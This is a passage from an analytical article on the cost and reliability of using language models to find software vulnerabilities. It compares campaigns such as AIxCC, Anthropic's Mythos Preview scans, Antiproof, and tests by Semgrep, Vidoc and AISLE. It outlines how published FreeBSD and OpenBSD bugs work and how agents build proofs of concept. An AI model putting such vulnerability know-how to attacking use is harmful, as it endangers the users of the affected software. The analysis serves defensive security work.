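Reports on other large campaigns also leave out run counts and costs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical, and 1,587 were real. Bajaj and colleagues found around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel by fuzzing with help from a model, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers. In XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, they ran agents on every combination of module and bug type, so each run had a narrow task.

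### DARPA's contest

There are much more detailed accounts of the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, each based on a real open-source project. The organisers had planted bugs in most of these projects, usually modelled on old vulnerabilities.

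According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and fixed 43. They also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, puts the total cost at $359,000. The teams spent $82,000 of this on 1.9 million queries to language models and the rest on computing. They used less than a quarter of their $350,000 in model credits.

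DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task, which Carney's slides define as the cost per success. A success could be a proof that a bug exists, a fix, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report or a correct grouping of these. At $152 each, the total of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes. Dividing the same total by the 72 different bugs, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per bug. That includes the cost of the fixes and of seven teams searching for the same bugs. Model use alone cost about $1,100 per bug.

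DARPA also reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, but that total probably includes the same code several times. The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain about 9.6 million lines in total, excluding comments and blank lines. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million of these lines and appeared in seven tasks, so it would contribute more than 34 million lines if each task were counted separately.

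For 30 of the 63 planted bugs, the systems didn't have to search the whole codebase because they were given the lines a developer had just changed. The changes that contained bugs were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Zhang and colleagues also found 34 of the 63 bugs without a language model, by running an ordinary fuzzer on the right entry points. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 bugs in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

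On the other hand, the results understate what some systems could do. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through, so they never got to look for some of the bugs. The teams also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

DARPA then offered the finalists prizes of up to $10,000 per project for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. The prize amounts don't show what the searches cost.

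### Narrowing the search before the model reads

Several academic groups have cut costs by letting conventional software do most of the searching. In the largest of these campaigns, *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) scanned 50 widely used projects with 136 million lines of code in total. Language models first wrote search rules based on known vulnerabilities. An ordinary program then applied the rules to each project, and a model examined only the places that matched.

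The rules picked out 17,574 places in the code. For 1,212 of them, the model wrote a test that triggered the suspected flaw in isolation. In 510 of those cases, the model also passed a stricter automatic check that required it to show what an attacker would gain on a realistic installation. The researchers chose 100 findings for human review and had received 12 CVE numbers by July 2026. The scans cost about $2,830, or $5.50 for each finding that passed the stricter check. This doesn't include the cost of writing the rules or of the human review.

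The cost depended mainly on how many places the rules picked out:

| Project | Lines | Places picked out | Passed stricter check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 16.1 million | 4,118 | 65 | $612 |
| FreeBSD | 19.5 million | 3,828 | 3 | $460 |
| Linux | 31.5 million | 466 | 6 | $76 |
| nginx (web server) | 213,000 | 62 | 2 | $39 |

Linux has about twice as much code as OpenBSD, but its scan cost an eighth as much because the rules picked out far fewer places. Linux may have fewer suspicious places, or the rules may fit it less well. Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known bugs in tests, but this doesn't settle the question, because its developers also built and refined the rules on known vulnerabilities. It may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

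*Revelio* (2026) reports an even lower cost. Its system, which looks for memory-safety bugs, found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for $300, or about $16 each. Seven have a CVE number or are waiting for one.

*Antaeus* (2026) looks for logic bugs. On 35 projects with known vulnerabilities, it cost about $27 per vulnerability found, compared with about $58 for a general agent. Its total cost was almost twice the agent's, but it found roughly four times as many of the vulnerabilities. The costs per vulnerability would be lower if new bugs counted too, so they aren't comparable with Revelio's.

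### Comparing the campaigns

The table also includes OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, described earlier. A dash means that the searchers have not published the figure.

| Campaign | Code searched | Runs | Cost | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, August 2025 | 53 tasks | 1.9 million model queries | $359,000 | 54 of 63 planted bugs, 18 real ones |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | – | about 1,000 | under $20,000 | several dozen |
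| Mythos Preview, FFmpeg | – | several hundred | about $10,000 | at least 4 |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD | hundreds of files | – | – | at least 1 |
| Mythos Preview, Linux | – | several thousand | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, OSS-Fuzz | about 1,000 projects | about 7,000 | – | 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, 10 at tier 5 |
| nano-analyzer, FreeBSD | 35,000 files, 7.5 million lines | one pass | under $100, with other work | several real bugs |
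| Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | – | – | – | 271 bugs fixed |
| Project Glasswing | over 1,000 projects | – | – | 23,019 reports, 1,587 of 1,752 checked were real |
| Revelio | – | – | $300 | 19 |
| Antiproof | 50 projects, 136 million lines | 17,574 places checked | $2,830 | 510 passed automatic check, 12 CVEs |
| OpenAI, Linux | 7 per cent of the kernel | – | $1.2 million | 1,724 reproduced, 948 giving full control |

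Only the OpenBSD and FFmpeg rows list both the number of agent runs and their cost. Neither row lists an exact number of confirmed bugs.

The cost per finding ranges from $5.50 for Antiproof to about $5,000 for AIxCC. Much of this difference comes from what the searchers count as a finding or a cost. Antiproof's $5.50 is for a finding that has passed an automatic check. Its cost per CVE number is about $236, based on the 12 it had received, and will fall if more arrive. OpenAI's total includes the cost of building attacks, AIxCC's includes the cost of fixes, and AISLE's excludes the time people spent on the findings.

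We also can't add up the findings to see how many bugs these programs contain, because different teams may have counted the same bug. Anthropic, AISLE and the Antiproof team all searched OpenBSD and FreeBSD within a few months of each other, while most of Anthropic's findings were still secret and unfixed. Shakevsky and colleagues count a bug as previously unknown if it affects the latest release and nobody has documented it publicly, so they would count a bug as new even if Anthropic had already reported it privately.

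All of these campaigns found something, which probably makes such searches look cheaper than they are. A company that spends $20,000 on a codebase and finds nothing has little reason to report the cost. Including such failures would raise the average cost, but nobody outside these companies knows how many there have been.

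## How much does it help to be told where to look?

Anthropic spent most of the money in its searches on code unrelated to the bug in question. A tester who already knows where the bug is can avoid that expense by giving a model only the relevant file or function. After Anthropic described some of the bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found, four security companies did this with publicly available models, and their results look contradictory. All eight models in one test found a bug that was the main finding in only two of 40 runs in another.

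Much of the difference comes from how much the testers told the models. Testers can give a model a whole codebase, a subsystem, a file, part of a file, a single function, or a function and a hint about the flaw. They can even give it the developers' fix. Commercial interest may also affect how Anthropic, AISLE, Semgrep, Vidoc Security and Theori (which makes a scanner called Xint Code) describe their results, since they all sell related products.

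### An easy bug and a subtle one

Most of the tests use the 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's network file-sharing server (NFS) and the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's networking code. Carlini and colleagues describe the FreeBSD bug as relatively easy to explain and the OpenBSD bug as "quite subtle".

The vulnerable FreeBSD function reserves a 128-byte buffer, writes a 32-byte header into it and then copies in login data from the network without checking that the data fits in the remaining 96 bytes. The server accepts up to 400 bytes of this data, so the copy can run 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The fixed buffer, the attacker-controlled length and the unchecked copy all appear within a few lines of each other. Models' training data probably includes many similar mistakes.

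The OpenBSD bug combines three mistakes: a missing check on where a range starts, a mishandled case that looks impossible, and a comparison that gives the wrong result when two numbers are far apart. In the case that looks impossible, the code deletes the only gap in its list of unconfirmed data and then tries to add another after the deleted one, so it writes to an invalid address (a null pointer) and crashes.

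The comparison goes wrong because the counter TCP uses to number its data returns to zero after about four billion (wraparound). To handle this, the code works out which of two numbers is later by going the shorter way round. On a clock face, this rule puts 5 after 12 and 10 after 5, yet 10 before 12. A start far outside the normal range can therefore pass two comparisons that should exclude each other. The first two mistakes are visible in the code, but finding the third takes arithmetic that nothing in the function prompts a reader to do.

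### A subsystem

Mythos Preview started from whole projects and found both bugs, though the OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs. In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026) narrowed Xint Code's search to the subsystems that contained the bugs. Xint Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also found both. In OpenBSD, it scanned the roughly 29,000 lines of networking code and reported five more vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not published.

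The scan that Becker and Martin describe covered 29,000 lines, about 0.2 per cent of the 16.1 million lines of OpenBSD that Shakevsky and colleagues scanned. Choosing the subsystem had therefore already excluded nearly all the code, although Becker and Martin stress that nobody selected functions or guided the scan. They say that Anthropic targeted subsystems too, but that doesn't match the scaffold that Carlini and colleagues describe, which ranks the files of a whole project.

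The white paper does not report costs or the number of scans. It shows that models older than Mythos Preview can find both bugs among tens of thousands of lines, but not how often they do so.

### A file, then a function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models eight tries each at the whole file that contained a bug, and eight more at the vulnerable function alone. The prompt was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file", which revealed that there was a vulnerability but not what kind.

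The table shows the number of successful runs out of eight. A FreeBSD run was successful if its main finding was in the right function. An OpenBSD run also had to identify at least two of the three mistakes above.

| Model | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
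| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| All models | 2 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run listings, which differ slightly from its totals. They exclude two DeepSeek runs that Semgrep marked because the model described the problem but, in at least one of them, concluded that the code was safe.

Models did far better when given the function rather than the file. At a hit rate of 2 in 40, it would take roughly 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the FreeBSD bug, compared with two at a rate of 34 in 40. The function-level scores are somewhat generous, because a model that sees only one function will name the right one whenever it reports anything. But Semgrep writes that Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all identified what the FreeBSD flaw was when given the function.

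This seems to conflict with Semgrep's headline claim that none of the models found either bug without "extremely revealing hints". The claim depends on strict scoring. Full marks on the FreeBSD bug required a run to state either the 304-byte overflow or the 400-byte limit behind it. Other code enforces that limit, so a model that sees only the function can't work it out. No run got full marks, even though all 16 runs by Opus and GPT-5.4 reported the flawed function and part of the mechanism.

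The strict scoring is easier to defend on the OpenBSD bug. Semgrep labels the bug's three parts with letters that appear to stand for the missing check, the wraparound and the null pointer. In the 40 function-level runs, the models found the missing check 32 times and the null pointer 29 times, but the wraparound only four times. A report that omits the wraparound describes a crash that seems impossible to cause, so a maintainer might reasonably reject it.

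Some of the file-level misses still mentioned the vulnerable function. Opus mentioned the FreeBSD one in seven of eight runs, but only after first blaming something else. Qwen mentioned the OpenBSD one in all eight runs, but as its main finding only once. Someone who read every suspicion in these answers would have seen the right function more often than the table suggests, but would also have had to read the wrong suspicions.

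### Letting the model divide the file

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results from a single file. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, with three attempts per model on each bug.

| Bug | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, file-sharing server | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, networking | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
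| Botan (encryption library), certificate check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video decoder | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library), certificate check | partial | partial |

Opus failed on the OpenBSD file in all eight of Semgrep's runs and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this extreme would happen less than 1% of the time, so the difference in set-up almost certainly affected the results.

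The main difference is that Vidoc first asked the model to plan the review and split the file into parts. It then started a separate agent on each part and told it which lines to focus on. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, and part 30 was the vulnerable function, in lines 1158 to 1215. Vidoc's published prompt names those lines, but the model chose them itself during planning, according to Vidoc's appendix. In effect, each agent got a function-sized task like the ones in Semgrep's second test.

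The agents could also open other files to check a suspicion, which would let an agent find FreeBSD's 400-byte limit, for example. Semgrep judged each run by its main finding, while Vidoc checked whether the model had reached the same root cause. A file can contain several suspicious places, and 42 agents can name different ones first.

GPT-5.4's failure on OpenBSD fits Semgrep's data, in which the model missed the wraparound in all eight attempts at the function. Opus identified it in only one of eight, so its three successes with Vidoc are more surprising. Either Vidoc's longer investigation helped, or Vidoc accepted less complete explanations.

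A model can look in the right place and still report the wrong bug, as happened in the wolfSSL runs. In the closest run, the model pointed out that the code ignores the result of a length calculation. The real bug is that the code never checks whether the chosen hash algorithm suits the type of key, so it can accept an unsuitable algorithm.

Scanning a file cost less than $30. Spread over 42 agents, that is at most about 70 cents each. These figures give a rough price for each piece of information about the FreeBSD bug, using the same method throughout:

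| What the searcher knows | Code left to search | Cost of one pass, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 million lines | about $185,000 |
| The subsystem | about 50 files | $1,500 |
| The file | 42 parts | $30 |
| The function | 1 part | $0.70 |

The estimate in the first row assumes that cost grows with the number of lines, and that the vulnerable file has only the 1,215 lines that the prompt implies. A longer file would lower the estimate. Knowing the file cuts the cost by a factor of roughly 6,000, and knowing the function cuts it by a further factor of 42. A $30 planning step can replace knowing the function, but it doesn't help find the file.

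Vidoc Security doesn't say what the agents on the other 41 parts reported. If each of them reported one plausible but false bug, the searcher would have to pick out the one real report among 42, and a table of successful attempts wouldn't show the false ones.

### A function and a hint

The models got the most help in the test that started the argument. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE, the company he founded, gave eight small or cheap models the vulnerable functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Each answer came from a single request, and the models had no tools.

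For FreeBSD, the prompt explained that the function handles login data from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet. All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE later repeated the test with seven of the models, and they found the bug in all 20 runs it lists. Fort admits that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for a bug. Several of them also claimed to see the overflow in the corrected function.

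Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole OpenBSD bug. Kimi K2 came close, and AISLE graded the other six models from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD bug as critical but called the OpenBSD code "robust".

Fort says the prompts often contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior". That hint is from the OpenBSD test, in which the model was asked whether the code had any vulnerabilities, then told to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around. The hint therefore supplied the one part of the bug that the models Semgrep tested almost never identified.

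Yet the hint didn't help as much as one might expect:

| Part of the OpenBSD bug | AISLE, with the hint (8 runs) | Semgrep, without it (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on the start | 1, and 1 in part | 32 |
| Null pointer | 3, and 2 in part | 29 |
| Wraparound | 2, and 1 in part | 4 |

With so few runs, the difference between two in eight and four in 40 is too small to show that the hint made models more likely to understand the wraparound. DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound in AISLE's test and dismissed it, but in Semgrep's test a version of the same model noticed it in two of eight runs without a hint.

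The larger gap is in the first two rows. Semgrep's models usually identified the missing check, while AISLE's mostly did not. Semgrep used stronger models on the whole, which probably explains some of the gap. But DeepSeek identified the missing check in all eight of Semgrep's runs and not in AISLE's single run, so the prompt may matter as well. Directing a model to the arithmetic may have made it less likely to examine the rest of the function. A proper test would give the same models both prompts, many times each.

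### Starting from the fix

A fix reveals even more than a hint, because it shows which lines the developers changed to remove the bug. In *Patch-to-PoC*, agents received the fixes for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and, for each one, had to write a program that triggers the bug on the unfixed kernel. The vulnerabilities came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrated attacks on Linux.

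| | GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | medium | extra high |
| Bugs reproduced | 47 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Average cost per bug attempted | $4.66 | $4.02 |
| Cost per bug reproduced | $9.91 | $7.18 |
| Reproduced without the developers' message | 36 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

The last row refers to the message that developers attach to a fix. Without it, the agents saw only the changed code. In eight of the 100 cases, the message included concrete steps for triggering the bug, and both models reproduced six of those eight. In most messages, developers only acknowledged that a problem existed, but removing these also lowered the success rate, even though the agents could still see the exact lines that had changed.

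Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results. The stronger model reproduced 59 per cent of the bugs that developers fixed before its training data ended and 52 per cent of those they fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More attempts helped little. The stronger model reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs in its first run and 52 in its second, for a combined total of 63 different bugs. If every bug had been equally likely to be reproduced, the total would have been about 79. A third attempt at the remaining bugs reproduced one more, and further attempts reproduced none. Some bugs were therefore nearly impossible for this agent to reproduce, even when it was given the fix.

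The researchers examined 13 bugs that no version of the agent could reproduce. In three cases the test environment was at fault, and in two the agent couldn't get the timing right. In the other eight, the agent had misunderstood the cause. One fix showed the correct location but misled the agent, because it changed how the kernel handles a certain kind of object and the accompanying message mentioned the same kind. The agent tried to corrupt such an object, but the bug corrupts a related one that neither the fix nor the message names.

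The agents in *Patch-to-PoC* cost four to five dollars a case, far more than AISLE's single requests, which must have cost well under a cent each. They had to prove the bug by crashing a running kernel, which took an average of 130 to 165 tool calls. A model that is told where a bug is doesn't have to search for it, but still has to understand and confirm it.

### Do small models suffice?

Fort argues that AISLE's results make the choice of model less important. He says a good system divides the code and gives each piece to a model with some context, so a test on an isolated function represents what the model would see in practice. Small models are also cheap enough to run on all the code, which he thinks works better than guessing where to use a more capable, expensive model.

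Critics replied that AISLE had removed the difficult part. Becker and Martin call recognizing a bug within a chosen function the easiest step, and say the hard parts are choosing the function beforehand and ruling out false reports afterwards. On Hacker News, tptacek, enraged_camel and BoiledCabbage made a similar objection. tptacek wrote that the models had distinguished the bug "when presented with it", and that this is a very different problem from finding it. Another commenter, elicash, thought people were misreading the post. elicash agreed with a reader who accepted the single function as a stand-in for running the model over every function but objected to the hint.

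For the FreeBSD bug, the evidence mostly supports AISLE. The models Semgrep tested recognised the flaw in the function without AISLE's explanation, and Qwen did so in seven of eight runs. Vidoc's planning step identified the right function without human help. In AISLE's later tests, small models usually found the bug even when given the whole file. Finding a simple overflow doesn't seem to require a very strong model or advance knowledge of where it is.

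Even with the function and the hint, seven of AISLE's eight models failed to explain the OpenBSD bug completely. Without the hint, only three of Semgrep's 40 function-level runs explained it completely and concluded that the code was vulnerable. A system that gave a small model every function in OpenBSD would probably have received an incomplete report of the bug or none. AISLE scanned the OpenBSD kernel but has not claimed to have found this bug there.

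A cheap model can be worth using even if its hit rate is low. GPT-OSS-20b costs $0.11 per million input tokens, about 1/227 of the $25 that AISLE guessed for Mythos Preview. If both models read the same amount, the small one finds a bug more cheaply as long as its hit rate is more than 1/227 of the large one's. Semgrep similarly notes that ten runs are worth it if each costs a tenth as much. But the small model has no advantage if its hit rate is zero, and eight or even 40 failures aren't enough to tell a rate of zero from one of 1 per cent.

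A searcher who has no hint can try every plausible one. Suppose the theatre's 40,000 lines of code form 800 functions, and a small model can judge one for a cent. Asking about every function once costs $8. Asking about each one 20 times, with a different kind of flaw to consider each time, costs $160, and one of those 20 questions could be about numbers that wrap around. Bajaj and colleagues did this with Apple's kernel, pairing every module with every bug type. A hint therefore saves at most the number of runs needed to try all the plausible alternatives. The critics are right that AISLE's models were given this help without having to search for it, but someone who didn't know the answer could also have provided it.

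Sorting through the 16,000 answers would be a bigger problem than the $160 cost. Each question about a flaw that isn't there is another chance for a false report, so the search is only useful if false reports can be discarded just as cheaply.

Fort's other claim, that ability in security doesn't rise steadily with a model's size or price, has some support from outside AISLE. In Semgrep's function-level test on OpenBSD, Qwen identified two parts of the bug in every run, while Gemini missed it all eight times. Later, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on flaws like the one in the online shop, where changing an order number reveals a stranger's invoice. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by share of known flaws found. An open model that cost $4.29 a run found a larger share and raised proportionally fewer false alarms.

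That comparison didn't run or score Mythos the same way as the others. Mythos ran inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep used a language model to mark Mythos's answers but an automatic matching rule for the others. The comparison also covers only one type of web flaw, so it is weak evidence about memory bugs in an operating system.

To settle the argument over the OpenBSD bug, someone would need to run a small model over the whole kernel, asking the same list of questions about every function, and count both the runs that explained the bug and all the false reports. Nobody has yet published such a test.

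## What does it cost to check the reports?

When a model searches a large codebase for bugs, it checks thousands of files that contain none. Even a small error rate on those files produces far more false reports than true ones, and someone has to tell them apart.

Suppose a security team uses a model to scan 35,000 files, of which 35 contain a real bug. The model detects two thirds of these bugs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean files. The team gets about 23 true reports and 1,748 false ones, so only about one report in 76 is true. Most reports are false because there are 999 clean files for every one with a bug.

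The team then runs a second check that removes 95 per cent of the false reports but also 10 per cent of the true ones, leaving about 108 reports, of which 21 are true.

The cost of human review depends on how long a person spends on each report. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied alarms from a conventional code scanner at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. A developer at Tencent spends about ten minutes on an alarm, and a second reviewer spends another ten on any alarm the first calls false. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of information security analysts at $124,910 a year, or about $60 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute review costs about $15. In the Tencent study, having a language model judge an alarm cost between $0.0011 and $0.12.

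| | Reports to read | Real bugs among them | Hours of review | Cost of review | Cost of second check, at most | Total per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 1,770 | 23 | 443 | $26,600 | – | $1,140 |
| With second check | 108 | 21 | 27 | $1,600 | $210 | about $90 |

Whether checking costs more than searching depends mainly on the price of a run. Reading the unfiltered reports would cost $26,600, or 76 cents for each of the 35,000 files. A run with a small model costs less than that, so checking would cost more than searching. At the $20 a run that Anthropic paid for OpenBSD, the search would cost $700,000 and the review would add 4 per cent.

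The $15 figure is probably too low for security reports, because the Tencent alarms concerned simple errors such as division by zero and the reviewers worked for the company that wrote the code. If each report took two hours, the unfiltered list would cost about $213,000 to check and the filtered list about $13,000.

### More passes, more false reports

A second pass over the same files finds some of the bugs the first one missed, but it also flags more clean files. The table continues the example without the second check, and assumes that each pass flags a different random 5 per cent of the clean files.

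| Pass | New real bugs | New false reports | Review cost per new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 | 1,748 | $1,140 |
| Second | 8 | 1,661 | $3,200 |
| Third | 3 | 1,578 | $9,100 |

The third pass takes as much compute as the first, but finding each bug it adds takes eight times as much checking. The increase is smaller if the model flags the same clean files every time, because nobody has to read those reports twice. In Snyk's repeated scans, about half of the findings outside the reference set appeared only once, so they fall somewhere between repeating the same reports and producing new ones every time.

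The team could keep only the reports that appear in both of the first two passes. That would cut the false reports to 87, but also the real bugs to about 16. The loss is much worse for hard bugs, since a bug with a hit rate of 8 per cent would appear in both passes less than 1 per cent of the time. Hard bugs are the reason for making many runs, so a searcher needs a way to check a report that has turned up only once.

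### Ways to check a report

| Check | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-error detector | Memory-safety bugs that a test triggers | Can't confirm logic bugs |
| Proof of concept (an input or short program that triggers the bug) | Any bug with a visible effect | The effect may be harmless or permitted |
| Second model | In principle, any bug | May make the same mistake as the first |
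| Human expert | Any bug | Takes minutes to hours |

Carlini and colleagues say that the memory-error detector AddressSanitizer separates real bugs from imagined ones perfectly, and that they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. But the detector needs a test that triggers the error. If the test runs without errors, the bug may still exist, because the test may be wrong.

A crash also doesn't prove that an attacker could cause it. A test could crash the theatre's server by freeing a booking record directly and then calling the reminder routine, even if no customer could make those two things happen in that order. The people who run a search therefore have to decide what a test may do. When Mozilla has a model look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, the model may rewrite only the browser code that runs inside the sandbox. The test simulates an attacker who already controls that part.

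Mozilla tried auditing Firefox with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in earlier years, and found that the models raised too many false alarms for large-scale use. Those models only read the code. Mozilla says agents raise fewer false alarms because they can write and run a test, then discard any suspected bug they can't reproduce.

Logic bugs, such as the one in the web shop that shows strangers' invoices, are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash. A test can show that one account can open another's invoice, but this might be allowed if the first account belongs to a teacher and the second to the teacher's school. Someone has to specify who may see which invoices before a program can check for violations. Carlini and colleagues write that their near-perfect validation doesn't extend to logic bugs.

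In one Firefox bug that Mozilla has made public, a web page's process, which an attacker may have taken over, could send any image to the browser's privileged main process for decoding. This is a flaw even if nothing crashes, because the main process shouldn't decode images from a source it can't trust. Mozilla says this kind of reasoning about trust is difficult to automate.

### Can a second model do the checking?

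The last agent in Carlini and colleagues' scaffold checks whether each reported bug is "real and interesting". This kind of check takes little compute and can be applied to any kind of bug, but it helps only if the checking model can recognise safe code.

Many models are bad at recognizing that a bug has been fixed. A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable function and the corrected one. They found the bug in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported it in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms, Qwen3 32B raised one and Codestral two, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. Most of the false reports were based on the claim that a negative length could get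 past the new check, but the code stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

A model's report is evidence of a bug only to the extent that models flag buggy code more often than safe code. In this test, they flagged buggy code 1.5 times as often. If one function in a thousand had a bug and the same ratio held, about 1.5 in a thousand flagged functions would have a bug. The test is hard because the corrected function looks almost the same as the vulnerable one, which isn't true of most safe code. Even GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is weak evidence, because three correct answers in a row are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63 per cent.

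AISLE did better in its later test on whole files, where each model reviewed its own suspicions in five rounds and could search the rest of the code. Six models found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the corrected file. Only three models took part in both tests. Their detections fell from nine in nine runs to six in nine, and their false alarms from four to one, so the review seems to have removed some true reports along with the false ones.

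The rates in the 35,000-file example are close to those of AISLE's second test. In AISLE's actual scan of FreeBSD, hundreds of reports passed the review. AISLE closely examined only the best 30 to 40, so it could have missed real bugs further down the list. Checking 40 reports at 15 minutes each takes ten hours and costs $600, at least six times what AISLE spent on models for the whole project.

Larger models are not always better checkers. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a user's text into a database command, which would be a serious flaw. The program stores three items in a list, including the user's text, then deletes the first item and reads the last, which is a harmless constant. GPT-OSS-20b followed these steps correctly, but most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger models reported a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, which had been perfect on the FreeBSD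 function, also got this program wrong.

Du and colleagues tested model-based checks on 433 of Tencent's alarms, of which 328 were false. With a basic prompt, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, removed 26 to 52 per cent of the false alarms but also discarded 16 to 38 per cent of the real bugs. The best system, LLM4PFA, first uses conventional analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspicious line. A language model then judges whether they can all hold at once. LLM4PFA removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms and kept 75 to 88 per cent of the real bugs.

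A stricter filter leaves fewer reports to read but can discard more real bugs. With GPT-4o, LLM4PFA removed 98 per cent of the false alarms but kept only 75 per cent of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94 per cent of the false alarms and kept 88 per cent of the real bugs. At those rates, the team in the example would read about 52 reports with GPT-4o and 125 with Claude Opus 4. The extra reading costs about $1,100 and yields three more real bugs, or roughly $360 each.

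### What reviewers found

Anthropic's Firefox reports were unusually accurate. Anthropic says all 112 were true positives, so the underlying false-positive rate is probably no higher than about 2.6 per cent. A true positive here is a real bug, but not necessarily a vulnerability. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 security bugs and 90 others. Some of the minor ones were assertion failures, in which the program stops because one of its built-in checks has failed.

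Anthropic did not check all of these reports by hand. One researcher reproduced the first bug on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues confirmed it. By the time they had filed it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla's staff could work this way because the reports came with small test cases that reproduced each crash quickly. They also valued the detailed proofs of concept and suggested fixes.

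Reviewers also have to decide how serious a bug is. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89 per cent of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. The larger review that Anthropic published in May 2026 covered only reports that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent described real bugs, but only 62.4 per cent kept a high or critical rating, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real bugs. Agreement may be lower in this review partly because selecting only high ratings includes the bugs the model overrated and leaves out those it underrated.

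The checks went much worse for curl, a program and library that transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes receiving a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities after someone with access to Mythos ran it on the project's 178,000 lines of code in May 2026. He and his security team spent several hours on the list, accepted one report as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about.

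The confirmation in the curl report had consisted of rereading the source code. The report listed no memory-safety bugs, so a memory-error detector couldn't have checked its findings. Checking them required knowing what behavior curl guarantees its users. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them.

Other batches gave similar results. Stenberg writes that a set of 45 findings contained five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. One finding had the facts backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg reports on 22 issues from an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI.

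| Reports | Checked | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 | 90 | 0 |
| Open-source projects, Mythos Preview, rated high or critical | 1,752 | 1,587 | – | 165 |
| curl, Mythos | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| curl, batch of 45 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| curl, Trail of Bits | 22 | 1 by 12 June | – | – |

Even when nearly every report describes a real bug, vulnerabilities can make up a fifth or less of the reports. The price per "valid finding" can therefore be several times lower than the price per vulnerability.

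### Who does the checking?

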